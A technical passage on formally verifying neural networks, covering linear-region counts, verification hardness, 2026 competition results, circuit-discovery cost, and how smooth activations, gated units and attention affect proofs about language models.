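Most of the proofs described so far concern networks with at most a few thousand neurons. Whether the method can reach larger networks depends on whether the task is to list a network's linear regions, prove one claim about the network, or find a small explanation of it. Listing the regions is already infeasible for small image classifiers. Proving a single claim can take much less computation, and verifiers have done it for a network with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Finding the smallest explanation is harder than proving a single claim, because each candidate explanation needs its own proof.

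### How many regions there are

A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, since each neuron is on or off. For one hidden layer, the hyperplane formula from earlier gives a lower limit if there are few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons. If all 300 were in one layer, the number of regions would be at most

C(300,0) + C(300,1) + … + C(300,5) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰,

whereas 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With 300 or more inputs, the formula also gives 2³⁰⁰. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons that reads such photographs, the limit is above 10²⁶⁰⁰.

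Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found in 2019 that deep networks have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum, both before and after training. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds on this finding. Hanin and Rolnick's bound for untrained networks is roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. For 300 neurons and five inputs, that is about 2.4 trillion. For 300 neurons and the 784 pixels of a digit image, the bound is uninformative because it far exceeds 2³⁰⁰, the number of possible on/off patterns of the neurons. Depth therefore adds fewer regions than it could, but the number of inputs remains a problem.

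The regions also have few faces. Fan and colleagues found this in ordinary networks, both before and after training. Every neuron could in principle contribute a face to the same region, and they constructed networks with such regions. They explain that in ordinary networks, later layers cut up regions that are already small, so two new boundaries rarely cross the same region.

Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. In the small example network, which has two inputs, this limit is four and every region has two neighbours. For digit images the limit is 1,568. A program could therefore examine one region and its neighbours, but there could be over a million regions two steps away. Gaines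 and Bi also found that regions containing data points tend to have more neighbours than others, so exploring near real data may take more computation than average.

Even counting the regions is difficult. Stargalla and colleagues proved that for networks with at least three hidden layers, a rough estimate is also hard to compute if regions are defined by the function the network computes on them. They translate a logical formula with n variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere except near inputs that satisfy the formula. The network has one region if no input satisfies the formula, and at least 2ⁿ + 1 otherwise. An efficient algorithm that could distinguish these two cases could therefore determine whether a formula can be satisfied, a problem with no known efficient solution. They note that this is a worst-case result, and that regions may be easier to count in networks trained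 in the usual way.

These results rule out any method that needs a complete list of regions. They matter less for verifiers, which don't need one.

### Why proving a claim can be hard

Ferlez and Shoukry note that Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard by encoding logical formulas as networks. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem. For example, suppose a formula contains the clause "p or q or not r", and the network's inputs p, q and r range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). One neuron computes ReLU(r − p − q). If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such neuron for every clause.

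The construction must also exclude values between 0 and 1, so it adds p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p. This term is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The sum of all the terms is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The claim "the output is positive for every input" therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on all networks could quickly solve every logic problem of this kind, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

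The construction needs only one hidden layer but one input per variable, so it doesn't contradict Ferlez and Shoukry's polynomial bound, which assumes a fixed number of inputs. They proved a similar bound for "two-level lattice" networks, which take the minimum within several groups of linear functions and then the maximum of those minimums. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in lattice form, but the result may be exponentially larger. An architecture that is easy to verify for its size may therefore need to be much larger to compute the same function.

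Stargalla and colleagues found a similar divide for comparing two networks. A fast algorithm can decide whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute exactly the same function, but with two or more hidden layers this becomes as hard as verification. Replacement models rarely match the original exactly, so researchers need a bound on the largest difference. Finding one is hard in the worst case even with one hidden layer, because one network could be the logical construction above and the other could always output zero.

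If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no verifier can be fast on every network. This does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify, or even that small networks built from logical formulas are. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, gave the correct answer for every one of these networks, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

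The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it is written, not just on the function it computes. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark modifies a network by splitting some neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the set of inputs, so that the new neurons switch within the set. The modified network computes the same function, but the proof is harder because the verifier has more undecided neurons.

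### What verifiers can prove today

In the regular part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
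| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photograph classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
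| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, VGG-16, had no unsettled problems, while the vision transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, had the most. The choice of problems partly explains this. For the transformers and the two sets of photograph classifiers, the benchmark organisers removed the claims that a basic verifier could already prove. The VGG-16 claims varied in difficulty. Some allowed all 150,528 input values to change, but others allowed only one pixel to change, which keeps most of the network's neurons in a fixed state.

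The breadth of the claim matters more. When the input is an image, the claim usually covers only small changes to that image. For the transformers, no pixel value could change by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. One benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Broader claims are common only for networks with few input variables. A benchmark for control systems with two to six inputs tests whether a safety condition holds over the whole range of possible states, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of its problems. The difference in breadth explains how the VGG-16 result can be consistent with the failure of Geng and colleagues to prove anything about patterns in the slightly larger VGG-19. A pattern can cover inputs from all over the image space, whereas the competition's claims stay close to one photograph.

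High scores can also be misleading. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But the benchmark's designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, and no tool found one in the remaining problems, so a program that always answered "true" would have received the same score as ACT. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. To catch such errors, the competition also includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN lost points for one wrong or unsupported answer on these.

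Language models are much larger than any of these networks. VGG-16 is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Qwen3-32B, used in the recent neuron studies, has 32 billion, about 230 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion. The VGG-16 benchmark dates from 2022, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows that VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's competition. The winner settled 3,164 problems, up from 2,575, but the increase does not measure progress because the number of regular benchmarks also rose, from 16 to 24. In the same period, the language models people want to explain became much larger.

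AI may speed up the development of verifiers. Two people used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect answers, so building a competitive verifier no longer takes years. However, Vibecheck combines most of the standard techniques, uses broadly the same methods as its rivals, and had trouble with the same benchmarks.

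### The cost of finding a small explanation

A verifier checks a claim it is given, but someone looking for a circuit must first find a claim that is true. The CIFAR-10 network that Hadad and colleagues studied has 72 components, which gives 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible circuits. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits from heads alone. Testing whether any one of these circuits is faithful over a set of inputs is a separate verification problem.

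*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case for ordinary feedforward networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. A fast algorithm can still find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, though this circuit may contain many useless components.

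As with verification, the worst case may not be typical. Researchers can also settle for Hadad and colleagues' one-by-one procedure, in which the number of proof attempts grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, each attempt took about 41 seconds on average. GPT-2's smallest version has 36,864 neurons in its feedforward layers. If each attempt took as long as it did in the small CIFAR-10 network, testing them all would take about 18 days on one machine, which is feasible. But proofs about GPT-2 as a whole would take much longer, if they could be completed at all. The main obstacle to this simpler kind of search is therefore the time each proof takes, rather than the number of possible circuits.

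The procedure keeps a component whenever the verifier runs out of time. On a large network, most attempts might time out, so the procedure could return almost the entire model.

### Proving one block at a time

Ladner and Althoff's plan to verify a language model block by block would keep each proof small, and the number of proofs would grow only in proportion to the number of blocks. Their attempt on GPT-2 stalled because the blocks' output sets did not fit inside the next block's box.

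Enlarging every box to fit could quickly make the sets far too wide, because the overestimates multiply. If each of GPT-2's 12 blocks made the set five times too wide, the last set would be about 244 million (5¹²) times too wide.

More computing time can reduce the overestimates, but it cannot help if a block actually spreads inputs that far. The plan therefore probably requires changing the model as well.

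### Training networks to be easier to verify

Training can make a network much easier to verify, as Tjeng and colleagues' two classifiers of digits showed. A common method computes the verifier's interval bounds during training, over a perturbation ball around each training image, and penalises the network if the bounds don't rule out a wrong class. Interval arithmetic failed to prove a true claim in the earlier example, but this training would adjust the weights until even that crude bound was positive.

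The 2026 competition included six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with a recent version of this method. For each one, α,β-CROWN tried to verify all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the class.

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
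|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training networks to withstand small changes to images makes them much less accurate. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, but the networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, which people can barely see, got fewer than 60% right.

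The wide network in the second line also shows how the verifier can hold back progress. It is more accurate than the standard network but has a lower certified accuracy. If all the timeouts had ended in proofs, certified accuracy would have been 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so nobody can tell which is more robust until verifiers settle those cases. On 60 problems from these six networks, chosen to include many difficult ones, α,β-CROWN settled 38 in the competition and Vibecheck settled 33.

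The method has another drawback for explanations, because a proof about a retrained network does not apply to the original one and so can't help an auditor assess a model already in use. Developers would have to train for verifiability from the start, and a loss of accuracy near the one in the table would be hard to accept in a commercial language model. Retraining only the replacement model, as Ladner and Althoff did, avoids this objection because the language model stays the same.

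### Restricting the claim

A claim can also cover only a small part of the model. In the competition's sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, of which the benchmark keeps 30. A classifier with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether the sentence is a request for medical advice. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, found the smallest box containing the paraphrases' numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. Verifiers handle a network of this size easily, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems. However, 61% of the claims were false, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. And because the proofs don't cover the language model, a new paraphrase could still produce numbers outside the box.

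A verifier can also keep the whole network but let only a few quantities vary. The competition's image generators, for example, had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance the generator received. It only has to consider pixel changes that the five inputs can cause.

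A related benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, comes closest to an explanation with a proof. The designers again put an image generator in front of the network, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers for the surroundings. In each of 60 problems, a simple linear formula describes the controller's behaviour in part of this input space, and the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. People can read the formula directly because it gives the steering response in terms of position and heading. The claim was true in 59 cases and false in one, and nine of the competing tools settled all 60.

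The designers chose these formulas and the areas they cover, rather than deriving them from the network's own linear regions. They allowed a margin of error so that one formula could cover an area even if the network is not linear throughout it. The verifier used the linear pieces only internally. The network has 203,000 parameters, more than most networks for which researchers have certified circuits or patterns, and the proofs were feasible because it has few inputs.

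The same approach could work for a large model if a few numbers can describe the relevant variation, such as the strength of one or two directions in its activations. The proof would then cover only the variation those numbers describe. In the aircraft example, it covers the images that the generator can produce, but a real camera may record rain, glare or an obstacle that the generator never shows. Adding inputs for these would make the proof cover more realistic conditions, but verification becomes harder as inputs are added, which is the problem the restriction was meant to avoid.

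## What changes with GELU, SwiGLU and attention

A network has exact linear regions only if every nonlinear step in it is piecewise linear. Current language models do not meet this condition because their neurons use smooth activation functions, the neurons in most models also multiply pairs of sums, and the attention and normalisation layers multiply and divide. Verifiers can still bound all of these operations, but an activation pattern no longer gives a single linear formula that could serve as an explanation.

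### The activation functions in current models

ReLU, GELU and Swish all have the form z × F(z), as *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) sets out. Here z is the sum entering a neuron, and F(z) is a gate that determines how much of z passes through:

- ReLU's gate is 0 if z ≤ 0 and 1 if z > 0.
- GELU's gate is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is below z.
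- Swish's gate is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swish is also known as SiLU.

At z = 1, ReLU, GELU and Swish give 1, 0.84 and 0.73. At z = −1 they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27, so a GELU or Swish neuron still has a nonzero output when its input is negative.

A SwiGLU layer computes two weighted sums, g and u, for each hidden unit, and the unit outputs Swish(g) × u. GeGLU is the same design with GELU in place of Swish.

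The original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). Gated units have since replaced both in most models. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted, citing Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, and *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) lists Gemma as a GeGLU model. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were among the leading open-weight models in a June 2026 ranking reproduced in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Both use SwiGLU, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026).

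Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, then changed the design. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, lists an activation function called SiTU-GLU. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, give its formula:

[4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)]

The tanh function is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The formula is therefore nearly the same as SwiGLU for small g and u, but for any input the first factor stays below 4 and the second stays between −25 and 25. These caps would help a verifier because they limit each unit's output, although the unit is still a product of two factors.

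### How far GELU is from ReLU

GELU is not linear on any interval, so a network built from it generally has no linear regions. A function that is linear on an interval has a second derivative of zero throughout that interval. GELU's second derivative is (2 − z²)φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, and it is zero only at z = ±√2.

GELU is still close to ReLU. For positive z, ReLU outputs z and GELU outputs zΦ(z), so they differ by z(1 − Φ(z)), and they differ by the same amount at −z. This difference is largest near |z| = 0.75, where it reaches 0.17, and falls to 0.004 at |z| = 3. Swish is further from ReLU, with a difference that peaks at 0.28 near |z| = 1.28 and is still 0.14 at |z| = 3.

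If we replace the ReLUs in the small example network with GELUs, both first-layer neurons output 0.84 at the input (1, 0), and the second layer gives v₂₁ = 0.151 and v₂₂ = −0.124. The margin y₁ − y₂ is 0.55, compared with 0.6 in the ReLU network. The neuron v₂₂, which was off in the ReLU network, now supplies almost half the margin. At (−1, 0), where the ReLU network had a tie, the GELU network gives y₁ = −0.056 and predicts class 2.

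We could try to prove things about the GELU network by analysing the ReLU network and allowing for an error of up to 0.17 in each neuron. At (1, 0), each first-layer neuron then outputs between 0.83 and 1. The sum entering v₂₁ is at least 0.215, so v₂₁ is at least 0.045, and v₂₂ is at most 0. Calculating the upper limits in the same way gives a margin between 0.09 and 1.01. This proves that the class is 1, but only narrowly, even though the network has just four hidden neurons.

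The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each feedforward layer, and each of Kimi K3's experts has as many hidden units. Suppose half of the weights for one output of a GELU layer this wide are 1 and the other half are −1. The GELU and ReLU versions can then differ by up to 1,536 × 0.17, or about 261, which happens when all the neurons with weight 1 have the largest possible error and the others have none. If every neuron had the largest error but the weights had random signs, the errors would mostly cancel and the difference would typically be about 9. The bound of 261 is sound but too loose to prove much. For Swish, the corresponding numbers are 428 and 15.

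A verifier can bound the error more tightly by using the range of each neuron's input. If a GELU neuron's input z stays between 3 and 4 throughout a perturbation ball, the error for that neuron is at most 0.004. The loss of precision comes mainly from neurons whose inputs are near zero.

### Products of linear functions

SwiGLU causes a bigger problem, which remains even if we replace its Swish with a ReLU. Each unit then outputs ReLU(g) × u, where g and u are affine functions of the input. When g is positive, the output is g × u, which is generally quadratic in the input rather than affine.

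The simplest case is x₁ × x₂, which equals 1 at (1, 1) and 9 at (3, 3). An affine function would equal the average of those values, 5, at the midpoint (2, 2), but the product equals 4. So even when we fix which units are on, the function after one layer is quadratic. The next layer multiplies quadratic functions together, so the degree doubles with every layer and can reach 4,096 after 12.

Several of the methods for ReLU networks depend on the pieces being affine. Finding the smallest margin on a region is a linear program for affine pieces, but for quadratic pieces it means minimising a quadratic function over a polyhedron, which is NP-hard in general. The corner check that Ataei and colleagues used for their trained regions also fails. For example, x₁ × x₂ is 1 at both (−1, −1) and (1, 1), but 0 halfway between them. Regions may also not be convex, because a neuron in the next layer can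 switch along a curve. The set of positive inputs where x₁ × x₂ is less than 1 contains (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3), but not the point halfway between them.

The error from replacing Swish with ReLU also grows, because the unit multiplies it by u. If u is 10, an error of 0.28 becomes 2.8. Plain SwiGLU has no limit on this error that holds for every input, but Kimi K3's capped version does.

### Attention and normalisation

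Even transformers with ReLUs are not piecewise linear as a whole, because of attention. An attention head computes a score for each pair of words by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, both linear functions of the head's input vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores a₁, a₂, … into weights, where word j gets e^(aⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The head multiplies these weights by value vectors, which are also linear functions of the input.

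Even a simple attention head is nonlinear. Suppose it attends to two words, the first with score x and value x and the second with score 0 and value 0. Its output is x × eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which is exactly Swish(x).

Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a model at a similar scale. RMSNorm, which Gemma 4 applies before and after its blocks, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. This function is not affine. It turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1.41). An affine function would turn the midpoint of the inputs, (0.5, 0.5), into the midpoint of the outputs, (0.71, 0.71), but RMSNorm turns it into (1, 1).

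Black and colleagues' exact account of polytopes covers networks with piecewise linear activations and no attention. They tested the idea on GPT-2, which has attention and GELUs. The on/off patterns they clustered there did not correspond to exact linear regions, so those results concern patterns of signs.

Some hard switches remain in the newest models. A routing layer in Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 expert subnetworks for each word, which allows about 7 × 10³³ selections per layer. Some of DeepSeek-V4's attention layers attend only to blocks of earlier text selected using scores computed with ReLUs. These choices divide the inputs into regions, and a verifier could treat each choice as a separate case. But the model's output can jump when one expert replaces another. Kimi K3's router also adds corrections to sigmoid scores before comparing them, so the boundaries between selections are curved.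 Within each region, the model still applies all its smooth operations.

### Splitting smooth functions

Branch and bound can handle smooth functions, but splitting no longer removes the error completely. For a GELU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between the parallel lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.341. Splitting at zero lets the verifier use a new pair of lines on each half, which reduces the largest gap between them from 0.341 to 0.088. With a ReLU, the same split would reduce the gap to zero. Each further halving of the interval cuts GELU's gap to roughly a quarter of its previous size. A claim whose smallest margin is above zero is therefore still provable in principle, but if that margin is exactly zero, the verifier may never settle the claim.

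Products work similarly. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1 and 3, the standard linear bounds allow any value from 3 to 5 for x₁ × x₂ when both are 2. Halving the range of one factor halves the largest error, and halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter. A SwiGLU unit needs these product bounds as well as bounds for its Swish.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a general method of this kind that is now part of α,β-CROWN. A ReLU has only one useful place to split, but a smooth function has many, so GenBaB searches for good split points in advance. For many possible input ranges, it looks for the split that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, and stores the results in a table. Building the table took 82 seconds for GELU, and it can be reused for every problem on the same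 model. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from its first attempt to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound.

Shi and colleagues tested it on small colour photographs, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. They trained the networks to resist attacks and removed problems that a basic verifier could solve or for which an attack had found a counterexample.

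| Network | Problems | Proved without splits | Splits on ReLUs only | Splits on all nonlinearities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | no ReLUs | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 200 | 100 | 33 | no ReLUs | 65 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | no ReLUs | 39 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 100 | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 100 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
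| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB clearly helps with GELU, although the benefit shrinks as the layers get wider. It seems to help transformers even more, but nearly all of that improvement came from splitting the ReLUs in their feedforward layers, and a transformer with SwiGLU has no ReLUs. Splitting the products, quotients and exponentials as well let it prove only one or two more claims per model.

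The results for LSTMs may be a better guide to SwiGLU. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes its input step by step and multiplies sigmoid gates by other values, much as a gated unit does. Splitting added only four or five proofs per hundred problems for the LSTMs. The comparison is rough because the LSTMs also pass information through several steps, which loosens the bounds.

### Bounds for softmax and normalisation

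Zhang and colleagues keep the product of a query and a key as a quadratic expression in the perturbation instead of replacing it with straight lines. This preserves information that interval arithmetic loses. For example, if α lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic allows α × α to be as low as −1, although a square is never negative. On a small test model, the method certified the most-attended word in about 28 percentage points more cases, on average, than CROWN. But multiplying two 100-term expressions can produce 10,000 terms, so the program has to merge the smallest ones into an error interval.

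A verifier can find the most-attended word without computing the softmax, because the word with the highest score always gets the highest weight. Claims about the sizes of the weights need the rule that the weights add up to 1. In DeepSeek-V4 they add up to less than 1, because the model adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator. This lets a head give all the words little weight. A verifier could restore the rule by treating the term as an extra word whose value is zero.

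Normalisation can even help by limiting how far the bounds can grow. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, shifts and scales a vector of d numbers so that their average is 0 and their squares add up to d. Before the layer applies its learned scales, no single number can exceed √(d − 1), which is 27.7 for GPT-2's 768 numbers. This limit holds for every input, so errors from earlier layers cannot push the bounds past it. But it is very loose, because the numbers are typically about 1 in size.

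Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 also normalise queries and keys, which limits the scores. If the vectors each have 128 numbers and the learned scales are 1, the usual attention score lies between −11.3 and 11.3. But one word can still get billions of times as much weight as another.

The method becomes slow as models grow, taking about 45 minutes per sample on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. On that model, Zhang and colleagues certified in 41% of cases that the most-attended word would not change, while attacks failed to change it in 91%. Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on error estimates obtained by sampling.

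### Soft regions

We can keep regions by making membership in them a matter of degree. Black and colleagues suggest "soft" polytopes for GELU and Swish, building on 2018 work by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk. A GELU neuron outputs Φ(z) × z, the average output of a neuron that is on with probability Φ(z) and off otherwise, so the activation pattern becomes a list of probabilities.

In the GELU version of the example network, each first-layer neuron has a 0.84 probability of being on at the input (1, 0). If we treat the two as independent, the pattern (on, on) has probability 0.71, (on, off) and (off, on) have 0.13 each, and (off, off) has 0.03. The second-layer neurons have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.37 of being on. The network's output at this input is exactly the average of the affine functions for all 16 full patterns, weighted by the patterns' probabilities.

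The same idea applies to other activation functions. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) writes tanh(x) as a mixture of the constants 1 and −1, with weights σ(2x) and 1 − σ(2x), and uses such mixtures to convert trained models.

This describes a smooth network faithfully at one input, but the weights change whenever the input does. A proof over a set of inputs must therefore bound how much the weights change, which linear relaxation already does. Also, in a layer with 3,072 GELUs, all 2³⁰⁷² patterns have nonzero weight.

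A compromise is to count a neuron as on only if its gate is above 0.99 and as off only if it is below 0.01. For GELU this means |z| is at least 2.33, so replacing GELU with ReLU causes an error of at most 0.023. For neurons in the first layer, the conditions are still linear inequalities, so the region is convex, and the layer is affine on it up to a small, known error. But in a layer with thousands of neurons, some will almost always have z close to zero, so patterns that fix every neuron would cover few inputs. Patterns that fix only some neurons look more practical, with the verifier bounding the rest in the usual way.

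### Freezing the gates and attention weights

An exact linear formula can describe a large model's output if it only has to hold at one input. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) runs a model on a sentence and records every gate, attention weight and normalisation factor. If these are held constant and the layers add no constant terms, every remaining step is linear in the vectors that represent the words. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary precision. Golden applied the method to models from six open families, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

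The matrices are often interpretable. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden broke each word's matrix into its strongest input and output directions and found the words closest to them. These included "most" and "one" for the output directions and "bridge" and "Marin" for the input directions, although some of the input words had no clear connection to the sentence. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix.

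As Golden notes, the formula does not hold even for inputs very close to the sentence. For example, a Swish neuron at z = 1 has a gate of 0.731, so the frozen formula is 0.731z. The true function has a slope of 0.928 there, because increasing z also opens the gate. At z = 1.1 the neuron outputs 0.825, while the frozen formula gives 0.804 and an ordinary tangent line gives 0.824. On a linear region of a ReLU network, freezing the gates gives the correct slope, so the same formula can describe both the output and its response to small changes, but in smooth networks these have different formulas.

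Matching the model's output exactly at one input is also a weak test, because for any nonzero input and any output, infinitely many matrices map one to the other. For example, take the product x₁ × x₂ at (2, 2). Freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, which attributes the whole output to x₂, while freezing x₂ gives 2x₁, which attributes it all to x₁. Both formulas give exactly 4. In SwiGLU, Golden freezes only the Swish factor, so the explanation leaves out how the input affected the gate. The readable directions suggest that this choice captures something useful, but the match with the model's output cannot confirm it.

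Frozen formulas could still be a starting point for proofs. If z stays between 0.9 and 1.1, the gate stays between 0.711 and 0.750, so the neuron's output is between 0.711z and 0.750z. Doing this for a whole language model would require bounds on every gate and attention weight, which Golden does not attempt.

### Bilinear layers

A more radical repair is to remove the Swish from SwiGLU and keep only the product g × u. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study these bilinear layers, which have no on/off states but do have simple algebra. Without constant terms, every output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Linear algebra can rewrite any such sum as

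λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each vᵢ is a direction (an eigenvector) and each number λᵢ (its eigenvalue) gives that direction's importance. For x₁ × x₂, the result is (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. At (3, 3) the first term is 9 and the second is 0.

This decomposition comes from the weights alone and holds for every input. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the leading directions looked like strokes of particular digits, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues hand-picked a feature that combines a negation such as "not" with a negative word and then favours positive words. Two directions dominated its computation, but their combined value had a correlation of only 0.66 with the feature's activation.

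Pearce and colleagues suggest, but do not carry out, a way to prove bounds with these layers. The first step is easy algebra. If an explanation keeps only the most important directions, the omitted terms add up to at most the largest omitted |λ| times the squared length of x. When x comes from an RMSNorm layer without learned scales, its squared length is always close to d, the number of entries. This would give an explanation of one layer's output with an error bound for every possible input, without the need for regions or branch and bound.

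The method is harder to apply to deep models. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on it, notes that the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pearce and colleagues therefore studied deeper models one layer at a time and used sparse autoencoders to choose which outputs to explain. The autoencoders' features depend on a dataset, so part of the explanation no longer comes from the weights alone. The method also leaves attention and normalisation unchanged.

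Using bilinear layers appears to reduce a model's quality only slightly. According to earlier results that Pearce and colleagues cite, bilinear layers do better than ReLU layers in language models and almost as well as SwiGLU. In their own tests, bilinear layers reached the same loss for the same training time and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. The earlier paper also reports that language models trained with SiLU can switch to bilinear layers through further training and reach the loss expected of a model that had them from the start. These were small models, so the effect on a leading model's quality is unknown.

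### Going back to ReLU

Developers could also return to ReLU. The comparison with bilinear layers suggests that this would reduce quality somewhat, but models whose units have hard on/off states can still be competitive. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a language model with 31.6 billion parameters, uses squared ReLU, which outputs 0 for negative z and z² for positive z. Its developers report better accuracy than other leading public models across a range of benchmarks, but they also changed much besides the activation function, so the results don't isolate the effect of squared ReLU.

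In a squared ReLU layer, the off neurons contribute exactly zero, so an explanation can leave them out without error. Partial patterns keep much of their usefulness. But the on neurons contribute quadratic terms, so the pieces are not linear.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to verification to simplify their activation functions. DeepSeek-V4's developers propose replacing SwiGLU with a function that takes little compute and needs no exponentials or division, because it would run faster on their hardware. Both ReLU and squared ReLU fit that description. If developers adopt such functions for speed, verification would benefit without anyone having to make sacrifices for it. But attention would still prevent exact linear regions.

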